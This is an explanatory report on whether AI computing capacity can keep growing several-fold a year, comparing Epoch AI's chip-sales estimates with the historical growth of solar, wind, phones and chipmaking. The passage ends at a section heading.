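# Can AI computing capacity keep growing several-fold a year? Historical industrial growth rates and the case that AI is different

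## What is disputed, and how growth in compute is measured

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. It comes from specialized chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, which companies install in data centers by the tens or hundreds of thousands. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. Industries that make physical things have rarely grown so fast, and forecasters disagree about whether the pace can last until 2030.

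A data center depends on a long chain of suppliers. The Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, or EUV tools, that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these tools in its factories ("fabs") to make the processors for nearly all leading AI chips. It starts with wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are typically 30 centimeters across (IAPS, *How AI Chips Are Made*). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies each processor with data, and TSMC joins memory and processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Other firms mount these units on boards and fit the boards into servers, along with ordinary processors, network links and cooling. Builders put up the hall, and a utility or an on-site power plant supplies the electricity. Chip production grows only as fast as its slowest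 step (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026), and a shortage of power leaves finished chips in warehouses.

### The argument from industrial history

Those who expect a slowdown start from a reference class, a set of past cases they consider comparable. Physical industries have seldom grown their output several-fold in a year, and the few that did seldom kept it up for more than a few years. Chips and data centers are physical goods, so they think AI compute will probably follow the same course.

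In 2024, Epoch AI compared the growth in compute for training AI models, about 4x a year, with the fastest growth of mobile phones (2x), solar power (1.5x) and human genome sequencing (3.3x). Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, finds no modern industrial precedent for sustained growth of this kind and suggests early electrification as the closest analogy. Even so, Epoch AI judged growth of 4x a year technically feasible through 2030, and Sharma considers 3.5x a year feasible until 2035 if chips become much more energy-efficient.

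The record alone is a fairly weak argument, because it gives no reason why AI chips should behave like solar panels. The argument is stronger with an explanation of why growth slows as an industry gets bigger. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) notes that fast doubling is much easier to sustain from a few hundred units to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. AI is no longer a small industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The largest buyers have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. If total spending grew at that rate for five more years, it would exceed a tenth of today's world output.

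Lead times, the delays between committing to a project and getting its output, also lengthen with scale. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), a lab that needs a few thousand chips can rent them almost at once. A lab that needs its own large data center typically waits one to two years, and demand large enough to require a new leading-edge fab involves a wait of four to five years. The essay's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Investors who want to see what one round of building earns before they pay for the next must therefore wait longer between rounds, which slows growth even if every round is profitable. The essay also notes, as a counterexample, that the AI company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

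Early growth could also draw on capacity that other industries had left behind. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Romeo Dean, describes how data center builders took over power equipment from old steel mills and car factories for two decades. They now build from scratch and compete with one another for inputs, including skilled workers.

The strongest version of the claim is that compute grew several-fold a year because the industry was small and could take over existing capacity. Now that the industry is large and has to pay for new factories, power plants and trained people, growth in compute should slow toward the rates other industries have achieved. Even so, there could still be far more compute in 2030 than in 2026.

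### Three replies

Patel and Dean base their argument on high returns. Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for three years of TSMC's capital spending, so the buyers of AI hardware can afford to finance their suppliers' expansion. Paying twice the going price for power generation would add only about 7% to the cost of a data center.

The next reply is that a buyer has to persuade only a few firms: TSMC for fabrication, ASML for EUV tools, three companies for memory and three large manufacturers for gas turbines. Patel and Dean do not make this argument separately, but their examples rely on it, since paying suppliers to expand is far more practical when there are few of them. Having so few suppliers is also a risk. Epoch AI describes the memory makers and ASML as chokepoints, and if one of them declines to expand, no one else can easily make up the difference.

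Another reply is that data centers could be modular. Patel and Dean compare today's data centers to cars that a mechanic assembles in a driveway from parts shipped from many places. They ask whether factories could instead produce whole compute halls, with racks, cooling and power equipment already wired, and ship them as modules to replace about 18 months of work on site. Growth would then depend more on factory output and less on construction crews, but in 2025 this was still a proposal.

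### Stock, new capacity and the largest training run

Writers on both sides switch between quantities that can grow at different rates. The compute stock is all the AI computing power installed at a given time. New capacity is the computing power that companies sell or install during a period, such as a quarter or a year. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model.

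The usual unit for both the stock and new capacity is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts other chips into this unit by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6x.

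The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed at which they actually work and the time they run. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 10^15 operations a second, the chips would have performed 10^26 FLOP. The run used about 4×10^25, because chips in a large cluster run below peak speed much of the time.

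Estimates of growth in computing capacity can confuse new capacity with total capacity. In January 2026 Epoch AI announced that total available computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, but it had fitted that trend to quarterly chip sales, which measure only the capacity added each quarter. The capacity sold also exceeds the capacity in use. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 were operating.

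An invented example shows how the growth rates can differ. Suppose the world starts with a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents and retires none of them. At the end of each year, one lab begins its largest training run on some share of the stock.

| Year | New capacity (millions) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Share used in largest run | Length of run | Size of run (million chip-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
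| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2% | 3 months | 1.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 4% | 3 months | 4.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 4% | 6 months | 14.4 |

From year 2 to year 3, new capacity does not grow. The stock still grows 1.5x, because another 20 million chips join the 40 million already there. The largest run grows 3x, because the lab also trains for twice as long. Measuring only training runs would therefore show rapid growth in a year when the factories had stopped expanding.

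Real figures differ less sharply. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled, new capacity grew 2.7x, and the compute available to OpenAI grew about 4x. When a stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new at year's end. If chip sales had then stayed flat throughout 2026, the stock would still have grown about 1.7x. A slowdown in production therefore shows up in new capacity before it is noticeable in the stock.

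Training runs have grown fastest of all. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends summarizing the trend as growth of 4x to 5x a year, and the largest run in Epoch AI's records in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Some of that growth cannot continue indefinitely, because it comes from labs using a larger share of the world's chips and training for longer. In one Epoch AI example, the two leading labs together start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute each year while the stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI thought labs were unlikely to train one model for more than a year, since they would want to adopt better algorithms and training techniques developed in the meantime.

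These distinctions weaken the best-known version of the historical comparison. The 4x figure that Epoch AI set beside phones and solar panels in 2024 is for training runs, and it includes better chips, longer runs and larger shares as well as more hardware. The solar figure counts only installed capacity. A closer match would be the ramp rate, the factor by which an industry expands its physical output each year, which can be roughly estimated from spending. The hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that own the largest data centers, have been raising capital spending about 1.7x a year, while chips have become about 1.3x as cost-effective each year. Multiplied together, these give 2.2x, somewhat below the growth in new capacity that Epoch AI measured for 2025, so the split between spending and chip improvement is only approximate. Still, Epoch AI finds that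 electricity use per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, which suggests that the need for power grows about as fast as spending on chips. A ramp rate near 1.7x is high for a large industry, but much less unusual than 4x.

### Doubling times and growth factors

Some sources report growth as a doubling time and others as a growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Converting between them takes one step. If a quantity doubles every T months, it doubles 12/T times in a year, so

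growth factor = 2^(12/T).

A doubling time of nine months gives growth of 2^(12/9), or about 2.5x a year, and seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3x. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual growth factor, so growth of 4x a year is a doubling every six months, and solar power's 1.5x is a doubling every 20 or 21 months. Industrial statistics usually give growth as a percentage, which is easy to misread next to these figures. Growth of 15% a year is a factor of 1.15x, and 2.5x a year is growth of 150%.

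Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in total growth within a few years. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every nine months grows about 100-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold. At 1.5x a year, it grows less than eightfold over the same period.

### Why forecasts of AI depend on the answer

Forecasts of AI progress to 2030 often assume that compute keeps growing quickly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the next several years, treats compute as a central factor in who can build and deploy advanced AI. Epoch AI's 2024 study attributed a significant part of the recent improvement in AI models to growing compute. It calculated that a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, exceeding GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If compute grows more slowly, a run of that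 size comes later. Epoch AI argues in its essay on lead times that labs would also have less compute for the experiments they use to find better algorithms.

Limits further up the supply chain matter for the same reason. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), conclude that human capital bottlenecks will probably limit chip manufacturing to at most 10^36 FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. They think this makes some near-term transformative AI scenarios less likely, but they still find a significant expansion of production plausible.

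It is harder to say how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow AI itself. Epoch AI does not expect a sudden stop. If spending stayed flat, the stock of compute would still grow for years, chips would keep improving, and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had. But Epoch AI estimates that once the leading labs have absorbed most of the world's supply, growth of 4x a year would require AI capital spending to more than double annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. It considers that feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

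## How fast AI compute has grown since 2022

Nearly all quoted growth rates for AI compute come from one database, Epoch AI's estimates of how many AI chips the main designers sell each quarter. Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Its October 2026 estimate of 2.5x a year since 2024 is lower because it leaves out 2023, when demand for Nvidia's new H100 surged after the release of ChatGPT and quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Epoch AI also estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025, which is consistent with both rates because growth in the stock lags growth in sales.

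### From chip sales to H100-equivalents

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from revenue. Its *Methodology* starts with the computing revenue reported by Nvidia, the largest seller, which was about $102 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia's managers tell investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to get the number of chips. The prices are uncertain, with a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024.

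The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025, worth about $23 billion at $43,000 each. A B300 can perform about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other chip designers. Google has its TPUs produced through Broadcom, a chip company, so Epoch AI infers Google's spending from Broadcom's statements. It then divides that spending by the modeled production cost per chip plus Broadcom's margin to estimate the number of TPUs. Its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips rely on one company disclosure, the size of known data centers and a few analysts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Trainium figures as its least certain, and most of its confidence intervals span about a factor of two.

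Nvidia's shipment figures are one good check on Epoch AI's estimates. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips to customers outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is therefore about 15% too low, but the missing chips would add only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents to a stock of roughly 20 million.

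The database leaves out several smaller product lines, such as Microsoft's Maia chips and those of the start-ups Cerebras and Groq. It counts chips on delivery, which can be months before they run, and does not subtract retired chips. These choices affect the level of the stock more than its growth. A bigger problem for the 3.3x figure is that the count includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI judged the effect minimal because these makers supplied less than 10% of production in early 2024. However, its own quarterly table shows them with about 25% of the compute sold in that period, so some of the measured growth comes from adding them to the count. The distortion is probably still small, because Nvidia, which the data cover throughout, sold about 32 times as much computing power in the third quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2022, or 3.2x a year.

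### Whether growth is already slowing

Growth in new capacity has clearly slowed since 2023, but 2023 was exceptional. In an older series from Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3x a year from 2019, so growth of 2.5x is still slightly above the longer-run average.

It is harder to tell whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds some signs that it has, but they are not statistically significant, and the timing of the data may exaggerate them. Growth tends to look low just before a new generation of chips arrives, because each generation abruptly raises the total computing power sold. Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. The 2.6x figure that Epoch AI reported in November also gives little sign of a further slowdown.

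Some suppliers are growing much faster than the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, about half of what all the tracked makers combined sold in the third quarter of 2025. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose 221% from a year earlier in its third fiscal quarter. But Google and Nvidia compete for the same production lines at TSMC, so Broadcom's growth may partly reflect a larger share of a limited supply.

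The stock will grow more slowly in 2026 even if sales stay on trend. It tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, a gain of about 13 million. If companies add 2.5 times as many in 2026, or about 33 million, the stock will reach 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. If sales kept growing 2.5x a year, the stock's annual growth would keep falling toward 2.5x.

The capacity of the largest data center is another measure of growth, though a noisy one. In September 2024 the largest was xAI's Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000. Epoch AI calculates that the record has grown 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months, but the trend is based on only ten observations. When Epoch randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x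 a year. Epoch projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in mid-2026, and it expects no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million each should then bring the record back to trend around the start of 2028, if they are built on schedule. Because a few huge projects set the records, capacity at the top grows in jumps, and a pause of about a year would be weak evidence of a slowdown.

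### How much of the growth is physical

A fair comparison with heavy industry has to exclude improvements in the chips themselves, either by measuring the growth of AI computing in money spent or by measuring it in electric power.

Growth in new compute equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about 1.8x as much in 2026 as they did in 2025. Epoch AI's newest estimate is that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), up from the 30% a year it has used as a longer-run average. If spending grows 1.8x a year, compute would grow 2.3x a year at the 30% rate and 2.7x at the 49% rate. The measured growth of 2.5x is between the two and corresponds to price-performance growth of about 40% a year.

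The newer estimate is better evidence of what buyers got because it weights each chip by the money spent on it, whereas an older Epoch AI series uses the release prices of complete eight-chip servers. But the 49% covers only 12 quarters, and during that time price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then grew roughly 2x a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Epoch AI also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. However, a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, the server version of the B300, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, an improvement of about 1.5x a year over nine years.

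The split is similar when measured by power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since mid-2024, or grown about 3.3x a year, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3x a year. More efficient chips would account for the difference, an improvement of about 1.4x a year in computing capacity per watt.

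This check is less independent than it looks because Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing capacity from their power capacity and the efficiency of the chips they probably use. The gap between the two records therefore partly reflects Epoch AI's own assumptions. The period also includes the switch from Hopper to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns an installed H100 about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, the server version of the first main Blackwell chip, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. Computing capacity per watt therefore rose about 1.8x between chips released two years apart, or 1.3x a year.

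Research on longer periods supports the lower figure. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, cite a historical efficiency gain of roughly 1.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the leading systems grew about 2.5x a year between 2019 and 2025. Their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year and their power needs 2.0x, so better chips account for about 1.3x a year, whether measured per dollar or per watt.

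The quarterly sales data are a more direct test. The table compares several measures of the same sales for the two companies that Epoch AI tracks throughout the period.

| Nvidia and Google AI chips sold | Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.5x | 1.1x | 1.7x |
| Spending on chips | 2.5x | 1.7x | 2.1x |
| Maximum power draw of the chips | 2.7x | 1.9x | 2.3x |
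| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 2.6x | 3.1x | 2.8x |

Physical growth accounts for almost all the growth in compute in the first year. Most buyers were still purchasing Hopper chips, and Nvidia's Chinese customers had moved to the H20, a much weaker model that complied with US export rules. Blackwell arrived in the second year, and compute grew slightly faster even though spending and power grew much more slowly. The slower growth in spending and power is better evidence of a slowdown than anything in the compute series alone, although two years of estimated sales do not establish a trend.

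The table also helps explain why 1.4x is a better figure than 1.5x for converting spending into H100-equivalents. Compute per dollar in the table grew just under 1.4x a year on average. The 49% estimate is higher partly because it also counts chips' speed in other number formats. The B300, for example, is no faster at 8-bit arithmetic than the B200 before it and costs more, but it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, and in the 49% series it counts as about a third more cost-effective.

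The number of chips is the least useful row because chips have become larger. Each Blackwell chip contains two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that TSMC cuts from a wafer, while a Hopper chip contains one of roughly the same size. Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but those chips contained about 1.8x as many dies, so its use of wafers must have grown by a similar factor. Physical growth in the latest year in the table was 1.7x to 1.9x, whether measured by dollars, wafers or watts.

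These estimates put recent physical growth at 1.7x to 2.3x a year, so the industry has been roughly doubling its annual physical output. Hyperscaler spending alone suggests 1.7x, the low end of that range. Better chips contribute another 1.3x to 1.5x a year. Because the two factors multiply, their shares are best compared by counting doublings. On that basis, physical expansion accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth in compute, and perhaps as much as three-quarters.

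### Why the choice of unit matters

A data center's size can be measured by its compute, power capacity or capital cost. A new one can set a record for compute without a larger site or more power if its chips are more efficient. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, has compute equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and capital costs of about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. By the efficiency figures Epoch AI uses, the same electricity could have supported about 1.6x as much compute if Amazon had installed GB200s instead of its own Trainium2 chips.

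People who disagree about whether AI can keep growing this fast tend to use one measure for past growth and another for growth to 2030. Sceptics can compare past growth in compute, at 3.3x a year, with the 1.5x that solar power achieved, and conclude that AI's growth has no precedent and cannot continue. Optimists can reply that spending on chips rose only 1.7x in the latest year of data. For 2030, optimists prefer to measure compute, or capacity for running AI agents, which has grown faster still, because better chips add to both without extra spending. Sceptics switch to dollars and gigawatts, which investors and utilities have to supply. Epoch AI estimates that US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking has already doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of GDP.

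Both uses are defensible as long as each comparison uses the same unit throughout. Wafers and gigawatts are the best units for comparing AI compute's growth with that of shipyards or steelworks, since they measure what suppliers have to build. Dollars are a reasonable substitute but can mislead. Nvidia keeps about 75% of the price of its chips as gross margin, so a change in its prices could alter spending considerably without changing what the factories make. Chip power leaves out servers, cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI calculated that the chips it had counted by early 2026 would draw over 10 gigawatts, and notes that a data center typically draws about twice as much as its chips alone.

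Compute is more relevant than physical output for forecasting AI, but suppliers have to meet the growth in physical output. If chips keep improving by 1.4x a year, physical output must grow about 1.8x a year for compute sales to grow 2.5x. Four years at that pace would raise annual physical output roughly tenfold and annual compute sales about 39-fold. If physical output instead grew only 1.3x a year, compute sales would still grow 1.8x a year, or about elevenfold over four years.

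## How fast industries have grown in peacetime

A few industries have grown their physical output 1.8x a year in peacetime, the pace AI's suppliers need to stay on trend, but nearly always while they were very small. The statistical case for a slowdown depends on how similar AI is to the industries in the historical record.

### Epoch AI's three comparisons

In 2024, Epoch AI compared the growth of AI training compute with three earlier growth spurts, which lasted seven to nine years. Mobile phone use grew 2x a year from 1980 to 1987, or about 128-fold in total. Solar power capacity grew 1.5x a year from 2001 to 2010 (about 38-fold), and genome sequencing grew 3.3x a year from 2008 to 2015 (about 4,300-fold).

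Phones and solar power grew mostly by adding physical equipment. Each new subscriber needed a handset and a share of a radio network, and a watt of solar capacity in 2010 took only slightly less panel than a watt in 2001. Growth in genome sequencing is more like growth in FLOP, because most of it came from better machines. The cost of sequencing one human genome fell roughly a thousandfold over the same seven years. If sequencing grew 4,300-fold while its unit cost fell a thousandfold, spending on it grew only about fourfold, or 1.2x a year.

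The 3.3x figure is therefore good evidence that technology can improve quickly, but it has little bearing on how fast factories can expand. Solar power and mobile phones are fairer comparisons for AI's physical growth, which has recently been 1.7x to 2.3x a year. That is faster than solar power grew at its fastest and about as fast as mobile phones grew.

### The S-curve

The standard model of how an industry slows down is the logistic curve, or S-curve. Growth starts out nearly exponential and weakens as the industry approaches a ceiling. If x is the industry's current size and K is the ceiling, then

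growth rate = r(1 − x/K),

where r is the growth rate at the very start, when x is tiny compared with K. The expression in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling that is still unfilled. An industry at 10% of its ceiling grows at 90% of its original rate, and an industry at 50% grows at half its original rate.

The formula uses continuous rates, so a yearly growth factor must first be converted by taking its natural logarithm. An industry that starts at 2.5x a year has r = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Halfway to the ceiling, its rate is 0.46, which is a pace of e^0.46, or about 1.6x a year. Because the industry keeps slowing, it grows only 1.4x over the next twelve months.

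| Year | Size (% of ceiling) | Growth during the year | Amount added (% of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | | |
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.4x | 3.5 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 2.3x | 7.8 |
| 3 | 28.6 | 2.1x | 14.8 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 1.8x | 21.4 |
| 5 | 71.4 | 1.4x | 21.4 |
| 6 | 86.2 | 1.2x | 14.8 |
| 7 | 94.0 | 1.1x | 7.8 |

The growth factor barely changes for the first three years, but three years later growth has almost stopped. If the second column is the installed stock, the last column is new capacity. In that case, suppliers notice the ceiling well before users do, because their sales are flat in year 5, when the stock is still growing 1.4x, and fall by almost a third in year 6.

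### What studies of many technologies found

Energy researchers have done most of the systematic work on growth rates, because climate plans depend on how fast new equipment can spread. *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies* (Wilson, 2009) compiles histories of oil refineries, coal, gas and nuclear power plants, wind turbines, passenger jets, cars and energy-saving light bulbs, some going back to the 1900s.

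Wilson first tried comparing annual growth rates but gave up because they start high when an industry is small and do not show how large it became. Wilson then fitted an S-curve to each technology and recorded the ceiling and the time the industry took to grow from 10% to 90% of it. That time equals ln 81 divided by the initial growth rate, so it would be less than five years for an industry that initially grew 2.5x a year and about thirteen years for one that grew 1.4x. Wilson kept a curve only if it explained at least 95% of the variation in the data and the industry had already reached 60% of the estimated ceiling.

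*Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (Wilson, 2012) compared nine technologies in the regions that adopted them first and found that larger expansions took longer. Each extra decade of growth went with an expansion about three times as large, after adjusting for the size of the energy system at the time. The threefold figure is rough, because it rests on only nine data points and the fitted line explains 63% of the variation. Still, the result suggests a trade-off between growing quickly and growing very large, which AI would have to avoid to stay on its current trend.

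Wilson also found that most of these industries spent decades building small units before they built large ones. For coal and gas plants, this early phase lasted about 50 years. The nuclear industry built 25 reactors over 10 years before moving to much larger ones. The resulting complexity raised costs and contributed to the industry's slowdown in the late 1970s.

Wind and solar power are more recent and have grown faster. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) measured their growth in every seven-year window between 1995 and 2010, the period when both grew fastest in percentage terms. Installed capacity grew by an average of 39% (about 1.4x) a year worldwide and 50% a year in the European Union.

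The same researchers collected 11 examples of unusually fast growth since 1938, including nuclear power in France, high-speed rail in China, internet hosts and smartphones. The examples grew by an average of 126% a year, or about 2.3x, but American production during the Second World War raises that average. Apart from Covid vaccinations, which the researchers set aside as an outlier, none of the other examples more than doubled in a year. In a guest post for Carbon Brief, they describe doubling capacity every year as unprecedented for energy technologies.

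This is probably the best single piece of evidence for a limit. The researchers chose these examples for their speed, and AI's recent physical growth is still near or above the fastest peacetime rates among them. The comparison is not exact, because most of their series measure a stock and the AI figures measure annual sales. But if sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock will grow at the same rate.

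Odenweller and colleagues used these rates to test plans for green hydrogen, which producers make by splitting water with renewable electricity. The European Union was aiming for 100 gigawatts of the equipment for this by 2030. The researchers put the chance of reaching that target at 0.2% if capacity grew as fast as wind and solar power had, and at 49% if it grew at the faster rates in their second sample. Later evidence supported their caution about announced projects. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, by Odenweller and Ueckerdt, tracked 190 projects over three years and found that developers had finished on schedule only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023. Announced AI data centers may be delayed too, but green hydrogen is a harsh comparison because it was too expensive for most uses and had hardly any market. AI companies already have paying customers for their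 computing power.

Growth can also be measured as the share of a country's electricity supply that a technology adds each year. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues fitted growth curves country by country. At its fastest, onshore wind typically added 0.8% of a country's total electricity supply a year, and solar added 0.6%. *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, their summary for the Breakthrough Institute, explains that the sample was the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity. Most countries with steadily growing wind or solar had already passed their peak rate. The fastest countries were small, with Ireland adding 2.6% a year from wind and Chile 1.8% from solar. Large countries rarely exceeded 1.5% for wind or 1.1% for solar.

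These percentages help explain why growth factors fall, though they are not growth factors themselves. Suppose a country adds solar power worth 0.6% of its electricity supply every year. When solar supplies 1% of the country's electricity, that addition makes solar output grow 1.6x in a year. When solar supplies 10%, the same addition makes it grow only 1.06x.

### Why early data do not show the ceiling

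If AI compute is on an S-curve, forecasters can't yet tell from the data how far along it is. Suppose two industries both start at a size of 1 and initially grow 2.5x a year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. After three years their sizes are 15.4 and 15.6, and after five years they are 89 and 97. The gap becomes obvious only in year seven, at 379 and 575, when the industry with the lower ceiling is already more than a third of the way to it. Estimates of AI chip sales are far too uncertain to reveal a gap of 9%, as in year five.

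Statistical simulations that Wilson cites support this. With errors of 5% in the data, estimates of the ceiling were accurate to within about 8% once an industry had reached 60% of it. The uncertainty rose steeply when the data stopped before the halfway point.

As a crude illustration of the problem, suppose a forecaster treats AI's growth of 3.3x a year since 2022 as the starting rate and its growth of 2.5x a year since 2024 as the current rate. By the formula, the industry is then at 23% of its ceiling, so it could grow to about four times its present size. But across the 90% confidence interval of the 3.3x estimate, the ceiling could be from 3 to 13 times the present size. Even that range is too narrow, because part of the slowdown came from the end of the 2023 surge in demand for H100s, which had nothing to do with a ceiling.

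The ceiling on an industry's growth can also move. Growth in gas-fired power leveled off in rich countries after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when US rules barred the use of natural gas for generating electricity. An S-curve fits that period well but does not predict the construction boom that followed a decade later. Wilson mentions a similar pattern in American electrification, where a first wave of growth was nearly complete before the Second World War and demand for televisions and air conditioning then started another. Something similar could happen in AI if a new use, such as agents that work for days at a time, created further demand.

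Growth in wind and solar power stops accelerating long before the market is full. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* that this growth accelerates only briefly within a country, until wind and solar supply no more than about 3% of its electricity. Their share then rises fairly steadily for a long time, by about 0.7 percentage points a year, with occasional spurts.

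Worldwide, however, solar power was still accelerating when the same group made its latest projections, partly because more countries keep adopting it. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues count 90 countries where solar power had taken off by 2023. In their central projection, solar's share of the world's electricity rises from about 5% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2030. That would add about one percentage point a year, which is faster than a typical country's peak in the earlier study by Cherp and colleagues. Yet solar's share would grow only about 1.14x a year, so solar power could be built at a record pace while its growth factor fell far below the 1.5x of the 2000s.

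The projection method of Jakhmola and colleagues also usefully tests how much history can predict. They simulated 13,000 imaginary worlds of 150 countries each and trained a statistical model to infer global growth from the progress of individual countries. Using data only up to 2015, the model predicted that onshore wind would supply 7.8% of the world's electricity in 2023, and the actual share was 7%. The model was more accurate than extending an S-curve or an exponential. It works because dozens of countries adopted wind and solar power early and have since passed their fastest growth. AI compute has no such early adopters. A few companies in one global supply chain account for most of its growth, and none has yet gone through a complete growth curve.

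### The chip industry's own record

Chipmaking is a precedent for AI hardware that has sustained exponential growth for decades. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4x a year. Sharma calculates that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled roughly four times as fast. But that calculation compares a whole training run, which may use tens of thousands of chips, with the transistors on a single chip. A fairer comparison would use all the transistors the industry makes.

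Little of the growth in transistor output has come from using more silicon. The total area of silicon wafers that chipmakers use has grown by only a few percent a year on average since 2000. If we take 4% as a round figure and assume for simplicity that chips stayed the same size, total transistor output would have grown about 1.5x a year. Smaller transistors would account for about nine-tenths of the doublings and additional wafers for the rest.

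AI compute has grown very differently, with more than half of its doublings coming from physical expansion. The chip industry's history is good evidence that chips can keep improving for a long time, and AI gains 1.3x to 1.5x a year from better chips, which is close to the historical pace. But that history does not show that the industry can nearly double its physical output every year, because it has not come close to doing so in recent decades.

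AI chips have outgrown the rest of the chip industry partly by taking a larger share of its output, which cannot continue indefinitely. If AI chips used 5% of a certain type of wafer and needed 1.8x as many each year, while total production grew 4% a year, they would need every such wafer in five to six years. Existing production is therefore the first ceiling on the S-curve, and after reaching it, AI could grow only as fast as chipmakers added factories.

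### Whether these are the right comparisons

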